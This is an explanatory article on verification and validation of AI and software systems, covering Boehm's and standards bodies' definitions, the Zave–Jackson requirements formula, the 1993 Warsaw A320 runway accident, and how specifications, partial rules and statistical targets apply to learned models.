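# Verification and validation of AI systems: meeting the specification and being fit for use

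## What verification and validation mean

Verification and validation (V&V) are two kinds of check on an engineered product. Verification checks that a system meets the specification its builders worked from. Validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use, in the conditions of that use. "Intended use" covers the task, users and setting the makers have in mind. The American software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?", and textbooks still repeat both questions.

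The distinction between verification and validation comes from software and systems engineering and is decades older than today's AI products. It still applies when a developer trains a system on examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, although the evidence for each changes. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it does what the supplier promised in its documents (verification) and whether those promises cover what matters on its own wards (validation).

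### How the definitions changed

Boehm's questions are easy to remember, but the formal definitions he published in 1984 draw the line somewhere else. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, reproduces them from his article in the magazine *IEEE Software*. Verification there means determining whether the products of one phase of development "fulfill the requirements established during the previous phase". Validation means evaluating software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". Neither definition mentions a user or a place of use. In both cases the engineer compares a product with something already written down, step by step in verification and once at the end in validation. (The year 1984 is not where Boehm's work on the subject begins: Boehm (1979), in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software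 requirements and design specifications*, had taken it up under almost the same title.)

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, kept to the same idea for a time. Its glossary standard, number 610, defined validation as determining whether software "satisfies specified requirements". But under the 2004 edition of its V&V standard, number 1012 (IEEE, 2005), since replaced, V&V checks what each development activity produces against the requirements for that activity, which is much like Boehm's verification. It also determines whether the software "satisfies its intended use and user needs".

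The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) similarly defines validation as confirmation, based on objective evidence, that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The European Union Agency for Railways' *Validation* reproduces this definition from a 2023 railway quality standard, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the same wording for AI. For verification, the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the standard used to certify companies' quality management, requires engineers to check that "design and development outputs meet the input requirements". ISO defines the general vocabulary in a companion standard, ISO 9000. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the new edition of that standard, replaces the 2015 edition and changes some definitions, so quotations from the 2015 text may be out of date.

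The change from "requirements" to "intended use" has a practical consequence. Suppose a tester finds that a program meets every written requirement, but the people who bought it still cannot do their work with it. The program passes validation under the 1984 definition but fails under the later one, and the failure shows a mistake in the requirements. The two definitions agree only when the written requirements fully capture the intended use, which is often in doubt. The later definition is more useful because it gives a name to a check that the earlier one leaves out.

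Both senses stayed in use, and many practitioners ignored the distinction. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traced "verification" to the Latin for "truth" and "validation" to the Latin for "to be worth". It said that verification proves that software matches its specification, and validation proves that the system "meets the operational goals". It also said that software practitioners no longer tried to sort their activities into the two, and treated V&V as a single concept. Armstrong's (2011) slides on how validation was losing its differentiation from verification included a definition of validation as ensuring compliance with "an original requirement", along with a note that validation rests on operational or field testing. A reader who sees "validation" in a supplier's report therefore has to find out which sense the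 supplier meant.

### From a need to a built system

Engineers start with a need, written in the user's own terms. They turn it into written requirements, which are conditions that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use. They then derive a written specification from the requirements. It states how the system itself must behave, precisely enough that somebody can check the system against it. Then they build the system. Many standards and textbooks use the word "requirement" for both requirements and specifications, which is partly why people are confused about what "compliance with requirements" means.

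The UC Irvine slides illustrate the steps with a controller for train doors. Passengers need to travel safely and to get off when they arrive. The corresponding requirements are that nobody should be able to fall from a moving train and everybody should be able to leave at a platform. The slides list two success criteria, which serve as the controller's specification. The doors lock and stay closed once ground speed reaches 1 mile per hour, and they open once ground speed is 0. A tester can easily verify a controller against these criteria by running it at various speeds and watching the doors.

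Such a tester could pass the controller and miss two problems. The first is that the criteria don't cover speeds between 0 and 1 mile per hour, a gap that a careful reader could find from the text alone. Spotting the second requires knowledge of railways. Trains stop between stations, sometimes in tunnels or on viaducts, and a controller that follows the criteria exactly will open the doors there. The controller works as specified, so the fault lies in the step from requirement to specification, which software theorists have since described formally.

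Each step in the chain can have its own check. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022) drew the chain as a diagram with questions along it. Before there is any design, engineers ask two questions about the needs, "Are the needs defined correctly?" and "Are we building the right thing?" Another question, "Did we build it right?", concerns the product. After development has finished, engineers ask whether the system is still right and whether they still have the right system. These last two questions matter because an unchanged system can stop being fit for use if its use changes.

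Whether a check is verification or validation depends on what the engineer compares the item with. Carson (2018), an engineer at Boeing, says that engineers validate top-level requirements against needs and verify lower-level requirements against the parent requirements from which they derive. Bahill and Henderson (2005), in *Requirements Development, Verification, and Validation Exhibited in Famous Failures*, treat verifying requirements, validating requirements, verifying a system and validating a system as separate tasks, all distinct from developing the requirements. They illustrate the differences with well-known systems whose engineers did these tasks correctly or incorrectly. In the railway example, an engineer verifies the controller's code by comparing it with the 1-mile-per-hour rule. The engineer can validate the rule itself without a train, by asking a train driver whether doors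 should open every time the speed reaches 0.

The usual picture of all this is the V-model. It grew up in the 1980s, at the aircraft company Hughes around 1982 and then separately in German defence procurement and in American satellite engineering. The left arm of the V runs downward from general to detailed: user needs, system requirements, specifications of the parts, detailed design. Construction is at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through a series of checks, and each check sits level with the document it answers to. For the train, the sequence goes roughly as follows:

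1. Programmers test each piece of the controller's code against its detailed design.
2. Engineers connect the controller to the speed sensor and the door motors, and test the assembly against the door specification.
3. They test the complete train against the system requirements.
4. The operator runs the train in service conditions and judges it against the needs at the top of the left arm.

The first three are verification and the fourth is validation. The pairing also means that whoever writes a requirement has to work out at the time how somebody will later check it. The UC Irvine slides recommend recording this in a verification cross-reference matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and columns for the method of checking (test, analysis, demonstration or inspection), the component responsible and the criterion for success. If nobody can state the criterion for success, the requirement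 is probably too vague to build from.

Taken literally, the drawing puts validation at the top of the right arm, at the end of the project, when a mistake about needs costs most to fix. Boehm's formal definition also put it at the end. IEEE rejected that timing and has V&V run in parallel with development, so that developers get the findings early enough to change the product.

A team can validate requirements and designs before building anything. A NASA software handbook recommends validating a requirements document through formal reviews, in which individual reviewers have assigned roles and follow set steps, and using functional demonstrations for questions such as "can the user do this". Course notes from Brigham Young University count prototypes, usability tests and frequent builds that users can try as validation. DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, uses the terms more strictly,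 so that engineers validate requirements and verify the end product. A driver who reads the rule about doors at 0 miles per hour will probably object within a minute. But readers can only object to situations they think of, and trials in the place of use turn up others.

### Four possible outcomes

A system can pass or fail each check separately, so there are four combinations. For example, a clinic might use a program to remind patients of their appointments. The program's entire specification is to send a text message 24 hours before each appointment. The clinic's purpose is to reduce missed appointments.

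| | Fit for its intended use | Not fit for its intended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Meets its specification** | Messages go out 24 hours ahead. The patients carry mobile phones, read the messages and turn up. | Messages go out 24 hours ahead, but most patients of this clinic gave landline numbers and never see them. Appointments go to waste as before. |
| **Does not meet its specification** | A fault sends the messages 26 hours ahead. Patients turn up just the same. | A fault in the handling of time zones sends the messages after the appointment has passed. |

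The two upper cells hold the same program in different clinics, so a tester who compared it with its specification would get the same result both times. Further verification would never reveal the landlines, because the specification contains nothing about telephones. More generally, according to the BYU notes, a team can complete its verification even while it is building the wrong product.

The lower left cell, where the supplier has broken the contract but the users are content, is less alarming but still a problem. The specification may have been stricter than anyone needed, in which case it makes sense to change the specification. But the program still has a fault, and satisfied users at one clinic are weak evidence that it will work at the next. If a clinic accepts bookings until 25 hours before an appointment, a program that looks for appointments 26 hours away would miss the latest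 bookings. Verification finds the fault before the program is moved to another clinic.

### The AI model and the system around it

An engineer checking an AI product could be checking the model or the whole system. An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It computes an output *f*(*x*; *θ*) from an input *x*, where *θ* stands for all the parameters. An AI system is the model plus everything that turns its output into an effect: the software that prepares the inputs, the rules that act on the outputs, the screen, and the people who read it.

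A spam filter shows the difference between a model and a system. For each email, the model estimates the probability of spam as a number between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter catches an email, and decide what happens to the caught mail. The same model loses far more genuine mail with a threshold of 0.5 than with one of 0.9. A wrongly caught invoice is a nuisance if users get a daily list of caught mail, but it can lose a company a customer if the filter deletes the mail at once. Engineers can verify a model on its own if they have a specification for it, but validation primarily concerns the system, because the system is what people use in a particular setting.

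Developers set the parameters by training the model rather than by hand. They collect training data, here emails that people have already marked as spam or genuine, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the marks as closely as possible. Good results on the training data are weak evidence that the model works, because a model with enough parameters can in effect memorise its examples and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore set some of the examples aside before training and measure the finished model on this held-out test data.

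Suppose a developer has 10,000 marked emails, trains a model on 8,000 of them and keeps 1,000 for the final test. (The other 1,000 come up below.) If the model misjudges 30 of the test emails, its measured error rate is 3%. Whether this figure counts as verification or validation depends on what it is compared with. If the specification calls for an error rate below 5% on this test set, the developer has verified that the model meets it. The figure is weaker evidence that the model is fit for use. The test emails came from the same collection as the training emails, so 3% is an estimate for mail of that kind. The error rate could be quite different at a law firm that handles wills and regularly receives genuine letters about unexpected inheritances.

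### Other meanings of the words

Machine-learning developers call the remaining 1,000 emails a "validation set", which has little to do with validation in the engineering sense. The developer uses this set to tune the model, for instance by trying twenty thresholds and keeping the one with the fewest errors. The chosen threshold's score is partly due to luck, so the developer then needs the untouched test set to measure the model's performance fairly.

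People who build computer simulations of physical processes, such as airflow over a wing, use both words much as Boehm did. They verify a program by checking whether it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether those are the right equations for the part of the world they want to predict.

Banks use "model validation" to mean the whole independent review of a model, including its theory, data, code and results over time. A bank's validation report therefore includes much that a software engineer would call verification.

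Clinical laboratories use "verification" and "validation" almost the other way round from software engineers. The manufacturer of a diagnostic test validates it, and a laboratory that buys the test then verifies it by confirming that it performs as the manufacturer claims when the laboratory's own staff run it on their own equipment. A software engineer would expect this check, made at the place of use, to be part of validation.

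## Why a system can meet its specification and still fail

The train doors that open in a tunnel and the text messages that go to landlines fail for the same reason. Each system meets its specification, but the specification leaves out something about the people or places around the system. In the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave described such failures using three statements and one logical relation between them.

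### The Zave and Jackson formula

Jackson and Zave separate the machine from its environment. The machine is the computer and its software, which the engineers build. The environment is the part of the world that the machine has to affect. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) counts the pilot, the engines, the atmosphere and the runway as part of the environment of an aircraft's control software. The machine and the environment meet only at certain points, such as sensors, buttons and motor switches, and the software can influence the rest of the world only through them.

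Three statements describe what the engineers are trying to do:

- *R* is the requirement, which concerns the environment.
- *D*, the domain assumptions, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.
- *S* is the specification, which concerns only the points where the machine meets the environment.

University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper on the subject, separates the three by grammatical mood. *R* and *S* express wishes, while *D* expresses a claim of fact. The formula that connects them is

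*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The sign ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts *D* and *S* must be able to deduce *R* from them without further knowledge of the world. Jackson insists on entailment because the weaker statement "if *D* and *S* hold, then *R* holds" could be true thanks to a fact nobody had written down. If the engineers have to deduce *R* step by step, a missing assumption shows up as a gap in the deduction.

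Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked through the case of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. But the software receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives one when somebody inserts a coin and another when somebody pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The engineers therefore need some facts about turnstiles:

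- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.

Suppose the specification is to unlock the barrier only while coins outnumber pushes, and to lock it again as soon as the two numbers are equal. Then a push can happen only when there is an unused coin, and at every moment

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left-hand inequality comes from the alternation of pushes and entries. The right-hand one comes from the specification together with the assumption about the lock. (A strict version also needs an assumption that nobody can push again before the locking signal arrives.)

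Suppose the lock is worn, and a firm push moves the barrier even when it's locked. Visitors then get in free because *D* is false, although the software sends every signal correctly. Or suppose children climb over the turnstile. Jackson and Zave define an entry as a visitor pushing the barrier all the way, so a climb isn't an entry and *R* remains true as written. The zoo still loses money, because *R* doesn't capture what the zoo wanted.

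The formula gives each check a place:

| Claim | What someone has to compare | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program satisfies *S* | The program with the specification | Verification |
| *D* and *S* entail *R* | The three statements with one another | Logical analysis, which many engineers count as verification |
| *D* is true | The assumptions with the surroundings | Validation |
| *R* is what people need | The requirement with the people concerned | Validation |

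Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the claim about the program is a matter of logic, since program code is a formal object, whereas *D* and *R* are about the real world and so the truth of the whole formula is an empirical matter. (For a model that learns from data, he counts the data as part of *S*, which makes even the claim about the program empirical.)

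*Gathering Requirements*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course slides, cites a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code, and most to poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The exact percentage probably shouldn't be given much weight, because accidents rarely have a single cause, and the one the slides use as an example had several.

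### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) is the official account.

An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The third is wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft's logic allowed them to operate only when there were signs of a landing:

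- The spoilers extended if both main landing gears carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots, about 133 km/h.
- The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were under that load. Wheel speed made no difference to them.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed.

The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers.

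Air traffic controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, against an operating limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched first. The flight recorder gives the sequence on the 2,800-metre runway:

| Time | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
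| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers touchdown |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full available power |
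| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The aircraft rolled along the runway for nine seconds and 755 metres with too little weight on its left gear to release the spoilers or reversers. The wheel brakes took effect even later, 13 seconds after touchdown, according to University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*. The tyres were also aquaplaning (riding on a film of water), probably from the start of the roll. At its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop.

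The reversers are the simplest part to put through the formula. The requirement has two halves: they must never open in the air (*R*₁), and they must open on the ground when the crew select them (*R*₂). The specification *S* is that they open, when selected, if and only if both gears carry the 6,300 kg load. Each half of the requirement relies on its own assumption:

- *D*₁: both gears carry that load only if the aircraft is on the ground.
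- *D*₂: if the aircraft is on the ground, both gears carry that load.

*D*₁ and *S* entail *R*₁, and *D*₂ and *S* entail *R*₂. At Warsaw *D*₁ held, but *D*₂ was false for nine seconds because the wings were still producing lift at that speed and the bank put what weight there was on the right gear. The spoilers would have reduced the lift and pushed the left gear down, but they too could not extend until the left gear was loaded or the left wheel was turning fast. *D*₂ must have looked like a modest assumption, because the two loads add up to only about a fifth of the aircraft's landing weight of 58,884 kg.

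The investigators found the aircraft "serviceable", and the recorded sequence matches the logic they described. If an engineer had simulated this landing on a test bench, with a load on the right gear and none on the left, the reversers would have stayed shut as specified, and the engineer would have recorded a pass.

In the Carnegie Mellon University slides' simplified version of the accident, reverse thrust depends on whether the wheels are turning, and the false assumption is that wheels always turn on the ground. But according to the accident report, the reversers had no wheel-speed condition, so a better wheel-speed sensor would not have affected them.

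The phrase "on the ground" is also ambiguous. For part of those nine seconds, the right wheels and the nose wheel had touched the runway but the left gear had not registered a landing. Jackson warns against basing requirements on everyday words like this. His example is "flight", which airline staff use all day without settling whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. The A320's designers replaced "on the ground" with a load that a sensor can detect. A specification needs a detectable condition, but the designers assumed that this load would show whether the aircraft was on the ground.

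The braking logic alone did not cause the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause, and considered that they could and should have abandoned the landing. It listed the design as something that limited the crew's use of the brakes, along with a manual that gave too little information about how far a faster landing extends the stopping distance. The designers could defend *D*₂ as reasonable for landings within the operating limits, but *D* would then also include the assumption that pilots stay within those limits in a storm, which was false too.

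### Why the two questions need different evidence

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Verification compares a system with a document, its specification.
2. Whether the system is fit for use also depends on what people need and on how the surroundings behave.
3. The document may misdescribe those needs or surroundings, and the comparison comes out the same whether it does or not.
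4. Therefore no amount of evidence that the system conforms to the document can settle whether it is fit for use.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of verification. A tester checking a turnstile may notice children climbing over it, but that is an observation about the zoo, and comparing the turnstile with the specification would not have revealed it. The example of the worn lock makes Premise 2 hard to deny.

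The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The aircraft, the specification and the test results can be identical in the Warsaw landing and in an ordinary landing on a dry runway, while *D*₂ is true in one and false in the other. An engineer therefore can't tell from this evidence which case applies. If the system is equally likely to pass the tests whether *D* is true or false, then passing them, even a thousand times, gives no reason to change one's confidence in *D*.

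In practice the two probabilities may differ slightly, because a company that verifies its software carefully is probably also careful about its assumptions. But a good verification record is only some evidence of the company's habits, and a customer could get better evidence about the assumptions by checking them.

Verification is still necessary, because to reach *R* by way of the formula, engineers must know both that the program satisfies *S* and that *D* is true. But they should not expect the evidence for *D* to be as good as the evidence for the program. On validating top-level specifications and assumptions, *IVOIRE* (2022), a project report on checking formal models, quotes the computer scientist John Rushby's remark that these do "not lend themselves to definitive proof". It may be possible to prove mathematically that a small program satisfies *S*, but nobody can prove in that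 sense that a lock will not wear out.

### Could a complete specification replace validation?

A critic might say that the Warsaw accident only shows what happens when a specification is bad. On this view, if the engineers had specified every relevant condition, including landings on one wheel in a storm, conformance would have been enough and validation would have added nothing.

In *Are my requirements complete?*, Meyer (2019) asks what a specification should be complete with respect to. To show that it leaves nothing out, engineers would need a fuller description of everything that people want and every constraint in the environment, and would then have to show that this description was complete too. Meyer accepts that nobody can be sure of having forgotten nothing, but he thinks that engineers can assess some narrower kinds of completeness.

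Jackson explains that the list of conditions tends to keep growing because any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, a rule that train doors open only at platforms works for ordinary stops in tunnels, but not when there is a fire and passengers need to get out.

Even a complete description can be false, or become false later. Jackson notes that a new system nearly always changes its environment, and that its effects on traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict. *D* has to describe the surroundings as they will be once the system is running, which nobody can observe while writing it.

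The critic has a point about software that runs in a well-defined environment, such as a routine that sorts lists for other programs. Manufacturers build computers to behave as their manuals describe, so a specification can get little wrong about the routine's environment. The main question left for validation is whether anybody needs lists sorted in that order. Very few systems that people use directly have such a well-defined environment.

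### Is validation just verification against a higher-level document?

Engineers who verify each requirement against its parent, as Carson recommends, may suspect that validation is the same kind of check. They compare each document in the chain from need to specification with the one above it, and on this view "validation" is a name for whichever comparison is one level up.

*IVOIRE* gives the example of a lift that can move only when its door is closed. An engineer who proves that a model of the lift has this property could call the work verification, because it is a safety check, or validation, because the customer asked for it. The same software tool can be used for both.

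For documents in the middle of the chain, the critic is right and the label hardly matters. But the top document has no other document above it, so somebody has to compare it with what people need. Jackson and Zave discuss the saying that one person's requirement is another's implementation, using their own example of a zoo turnstile. The requirement could be about controlling the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might even recommend selling the zoo for its land. Jackson and Zave stop the regress by listing in plain language the events that the requirement is about, such as coins, pushes and entries. The list makes clear to the zoo's managers what they are agreeing to, though it can't show that the zoo picked the right level.

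A higher-level document may also lack the detail an engineer needs. School teachers visiting the zoo may want to pay for a whole class before any of the children go in, so the requirement must not force payments and entries to alternate. An instruction to "charge for admission" doesn't specify this, and an engineer would have to learn it from someone who knows how the zoo works.

The critic's strongest objection concerns *D*, which isn't in the chain. "Nobody can push a locked barrier" is a claim about a piece of metal, not a wish that follows from a larger wish. The lock's manufacturer may repeat the claim in a data sheet, but checking *D* against the data sheet only helps if somebody has tested a lock.

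The distinction is therefore useful in practice even though the boundary moves. According to *the engineering roles of requirements and specification*, people who confuse requirements with specifications are unclear about what to validate and what to validate it against. The same paper criticizes a later version of Jackson and Zave's model for not explaining how to use it to assure that a system is valid. That criticism seems fair, because the formula identifies the assumptions that someone must check but not how to check them, which requires knowledge of the domain, such as locks or landing gear.

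### If it works in practice, does conformance matter?

Other critics would drop verification instead. They argue that passengers don't care whether an aircraft matches a document, and that years of successful use in real conditions test the program, the assumptions and the requirement together, which no comparison on paper can do.

A good record is strong evidence about ordinary conditions but much weaker evidence about rare failures. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had completed 6,721 cycles of take-off and landing. Suppose its braking system had worked properly every time. If each landing has an independent probability *p* of a braking failure, the chance of *n* landings without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, 6,721 landings without a failure would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 1 in 2,240, which no airline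 could accept. The record is even weaker evidence about landings in weather like that at Warsaw, because most of the earlier landings presumably took place in better weather.

Conformance tests would not have revealed the problem at Warsaw either, as the imaginary bench test showed. But engineers can reason about a written specification. An engineer who reads that both gears must carry a load can ask what happens when only one does, without waiting for it to happen in a storm.

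It is also hard to identify the cause of a failure from results in use alone. An aircraft can run off a runway because a sensor broke, because the program contained an error, because an assumption was false or because the crew landed too fast. The investigators could separate these possibilities because they could compare the flight recorder's data with a description of the braking logic. The remedy depended on the cause. If the aircraft had departed from its specification, the sensible remedy would have been to repair the part or correct the program. Because the aircraft had met its specification, the investigators asked Airbus to look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whether or not the conditions were met, which amounts to changing *S*.

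A system's record in use comes from the version that people used, so it is an uncertain guide to how a changed version will behave. Suppose Airbus had lowered the load threshold from 6,300 kg to a much smaller figure. Thousands of good landings under the old rule would not show that the new one was safe. With the formula, an engineer can at least see what to check. A lower threshold makes *D*₂ more likely to hold, so the reversers are more likely to be available on the ground. But it also makes *D*₁ less likely to hold, because a brief bounce might produce the load while the aircraft was barely down.

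Users of a spam filter see its mistakes every day and can usually undo them, so for most purposes its developer can reasonably rely on how well it works in use. The case for checking a system against its specification is much stronger when failures are rare, damaging or hard to trace.

### Which check should come first?

*IVOIRE* presents arguments for starting with either verification or validation. Validating the behaviour of software that is still incorrect seems a waste of time, but it is equally wasteful to verify software thoroughly and then discover that it doesn't behave as anyone wanted. The report calls the choice subjective and gives the two activities equal standing.

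The formula allows a more definite answer, because validation covers more than one claim, and some can be checked earlier than others. Engineers can and should examine *R* and *D* before any program exists, since *S* derives from both. If *D*₂ is false, a specification that relies on it is inadequate, and testers will spend their time checking the program against the wrong document. In the Carnegie Mellon University slides, developers follow this order when they state the requirement, identify the assumptions, write a specification and check whether the entailment holds. If it doesn't, they go back to the beginning.

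Developers should usually verify a program before putting it into real use. One reason is safety. They should find out whether an aircraft's thrust reversers can open in the air before it flies. Another reason is that results from a program that doesn't satisfy *S* are hard to interpret. If visitors get into the zoo without paying and the software is known to send the wrong signals, the zoo can't tell whether its lock is also faulty.

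Prototypes are a sensible exception. Customers often don't know what they want until they see it, as the slides note, and a rough version that fails half its specification may be enough to find out. The slides also describe a method that needs no working model, in which a person secretly stands in for the software, for example by typing a chatbot's replies. If users have no use for the replies, the developers learn this before they have written a specification to verify against.

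## What counts as a specification when behaviour is learned from data

Verification needs a specification, but the developers of a learned model may not have one. Airbus engineers could write a rule, based on loads and switches, for when an A320's thrust reversers should open. Nobody has written such a rule for telling a tumour from a harmless shadow on a scan, so developers train a model on scans that doctors have labelled. In the software engineering textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) concludes that judging the quality of such a model is validation and never verification.

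### Kästner's argument

Kästner compares two functions. One takes a date and returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar. Its specification settles the right answer for every valid date, so a single wrong answer is a bug, and no customer would accept a version that worked for 99% of dates. The other function takes a radiology image and some facts about the patient, and returns "cancer" or "no cancer". A model that gets 90% of these right might be pretty good, and a developer wouldn't reject it over one mistake. His argument from this contrast has four steps:

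1. Developers use machine learning where they can't write down which output is correct for each input.
2. Without such a specification, there is no standard of correctness to verify a model against.
3. People can still ask whether the model is useful enough for a task, which is a validation question.
4. Therefore evaluating a model's quality is validation.

On one view, a trained model is itself a kind of specification, because a learning algorithm generalises from data to a model much as an engineer gathering requirements generalises from interviews to a specification. The software that runs the model is then the implementation, which engineers can test in the ordinary way.

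Step 1 is true of many models, but developers who can't write a procedure for a task may still be able to state exactly what counts as success. The rules of chess define checkmate, although nobody can write out the best move for every position, and a developer can verify that a chess model makes only legal moves. Success for the cancer model is also easy to state, since it should answer "cancer" if and only if the patient has cancer. But this is a requirement in Jackson and Zave's sense, not a specification, because it concerns the patient and the model receives only pixels, much as the zoo's software received signals about coins and pushes but none about visitors. Nobody can state in terms of pixels when the model should answer "cancer".

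Step 2 is too strong. Kästner himself says that comprehensive, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software, where engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete descriptions. If verification required a complete specification, few ordinary programs could be verified either. Engineers verify a program against whatever statements about its behaviour are precise enough to check, and developers can make some such statements about learned models too.

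The last step doesn't follow from the others. Like the spam filter's error rate, a good score on held-out data can show that a model meets a target without showing that it is fit for a particular hospital. Kästner would not rely on such a score alone. He also wants a clinical trial of the whole system and monitoring once doctors use it.

The argument is most convincing about where the pass mark comes from. Kästner supposes that about 1 in 2,000 people screened has cancer. A model that always answers "no cancer" would be right more than 99.9% of the time but miss every case. Somebody has to decide how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable, which they can only do by considering how the mistakes affect patients. That decision is part of validation, and checking a model against the agreed figures is then verification.

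### Rules that cover part of the behaviour

A developer who can't give the right answer for every input can often say something about the answers. Kästner calls such statements partial specifications. Writing *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, some of his examples are:

- A cancer model should give the same answer after somebody crops the image slightly: *f*(*x*) = *f*(crop(*x*)).
- If two customers differ only in income, a credit model should not give the richer one a lower limit: *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(increase_income(*x*)).
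- Inserting "not" into a sentence of the form "A is B" should reverse its sentiment score, on a scale from 0 to 1: *f*(negate(*x*)) = 1 − *f*(*x*).

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how two outputs should be related when the inputs differ in a known way. Testers can check one without knowing the right answer for either input, so the test inputs, such as images, don't need labels. A safety limit is an even simpler specification. If a model recommends insulin doses, engineers can set a maximum and enforce it with a line of ordinary code that runs after the model. For some neural networks, they can also prove that the output never exceeds a limit.

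Models trained in the usual way can do badly at following logical rules about their outputs. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which models label the things they detect in 22 videos of road scenes. There are 41 possible labels and 243 rules about which labels can go together. For instance, a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Six models learned the task from the videos, and at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever level of confidence the testers required before counting a label.

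In the second example, diabetes risk, a person's chance of developing the disease within ten years can't be lower than their chance within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained several kinds of model on records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the risk at each horizon from one year to ten. For about 20% of patients, two of the simpler kinds, logistic regression and random forests, predicted a risk that fell at some point as the horizon lengthened. For neural networks and XGBoost, another popular method, the figure was over 99%.

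These results are less surprising than they look, because nobody had built the rules into the models. Giunchiglia and colleagues also accept that the diabetes errors would probably do little harm. I find it more telling that lower accuracy did not always mean more violations, since the random forests had the lowest score at the five-year horizon and the fewest violations.

Checking the rule therefore turned up a fault that the accuracy score did not reflect.

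A useless model can satisfy partial rules. A sentiment model that outputs 0.5 for every sentence satisfies the rule about "not", and a cancer model that always answers "no cancer" satisfies the rule about cropping. A rule can also be wrong. Cropping might remove a tumour at the edge of the image, and then the answer should change. Swapping the gender on a loan application doesn't change other details that correlate with gender, so a model could pass that test and still treat women worse. Verifying a model against rules is of little use until developers have validated the rules.

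### Statistical targets

A developer can also specify how often the model should be right. Such a target needs a population of inputs *P*, a measure of error ℓ and a threshold *ε*. The model *f* meets it if its average error over the population is low enough:

E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)] ≤ *ε*, for inputs *X* with correct answers *Y* drawn from *P*

Kästner rejects the view that models differ from ordinary software only in having a probabilistic specification. He correctly points out that most trained models are deterministic, so running the cancer model again on the same scan will produce the same answer, right or wrong. But a statistical target concerns a population of scans, not repeated runs on one scan. Similarly, a factory can verify that fewer than 1% of its bolts are defective without being able to predict which ones.

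An average over everything can hide a serious weakness, so it helps to set separate targets for different conditions. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, give an example for the part of a self-driving car that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

| Conditions | Share of test data | Pedestrians correctly recognised | Vehicles correctly recognised |
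| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

If pedestrians are spread over the conditions in the same shares, a model that exactly meets these targets recognises 88% of them overall. A model that recognises every pedestrian by day but only 70% at night also reaches 88%, and only the separate targets rule it out.

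### Test data as the requirement

Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. When developers split one collection of data into training and test sets, nobody knows how closely the test data resemble what a car will meet on the road. Under the proposal, the developer and the client agree at the start what the test data should cover. The developer can then design the training data to reach the targets, for instance by adding night scenes if the model is weak at night.

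A fixed set of test files gives verification something definite to check against, but it makes a poor specification because a program that stored each test image with its label would score 100%. The specification has to describe the population, and the test files should be a sample from it that the developer hasn't used for training.

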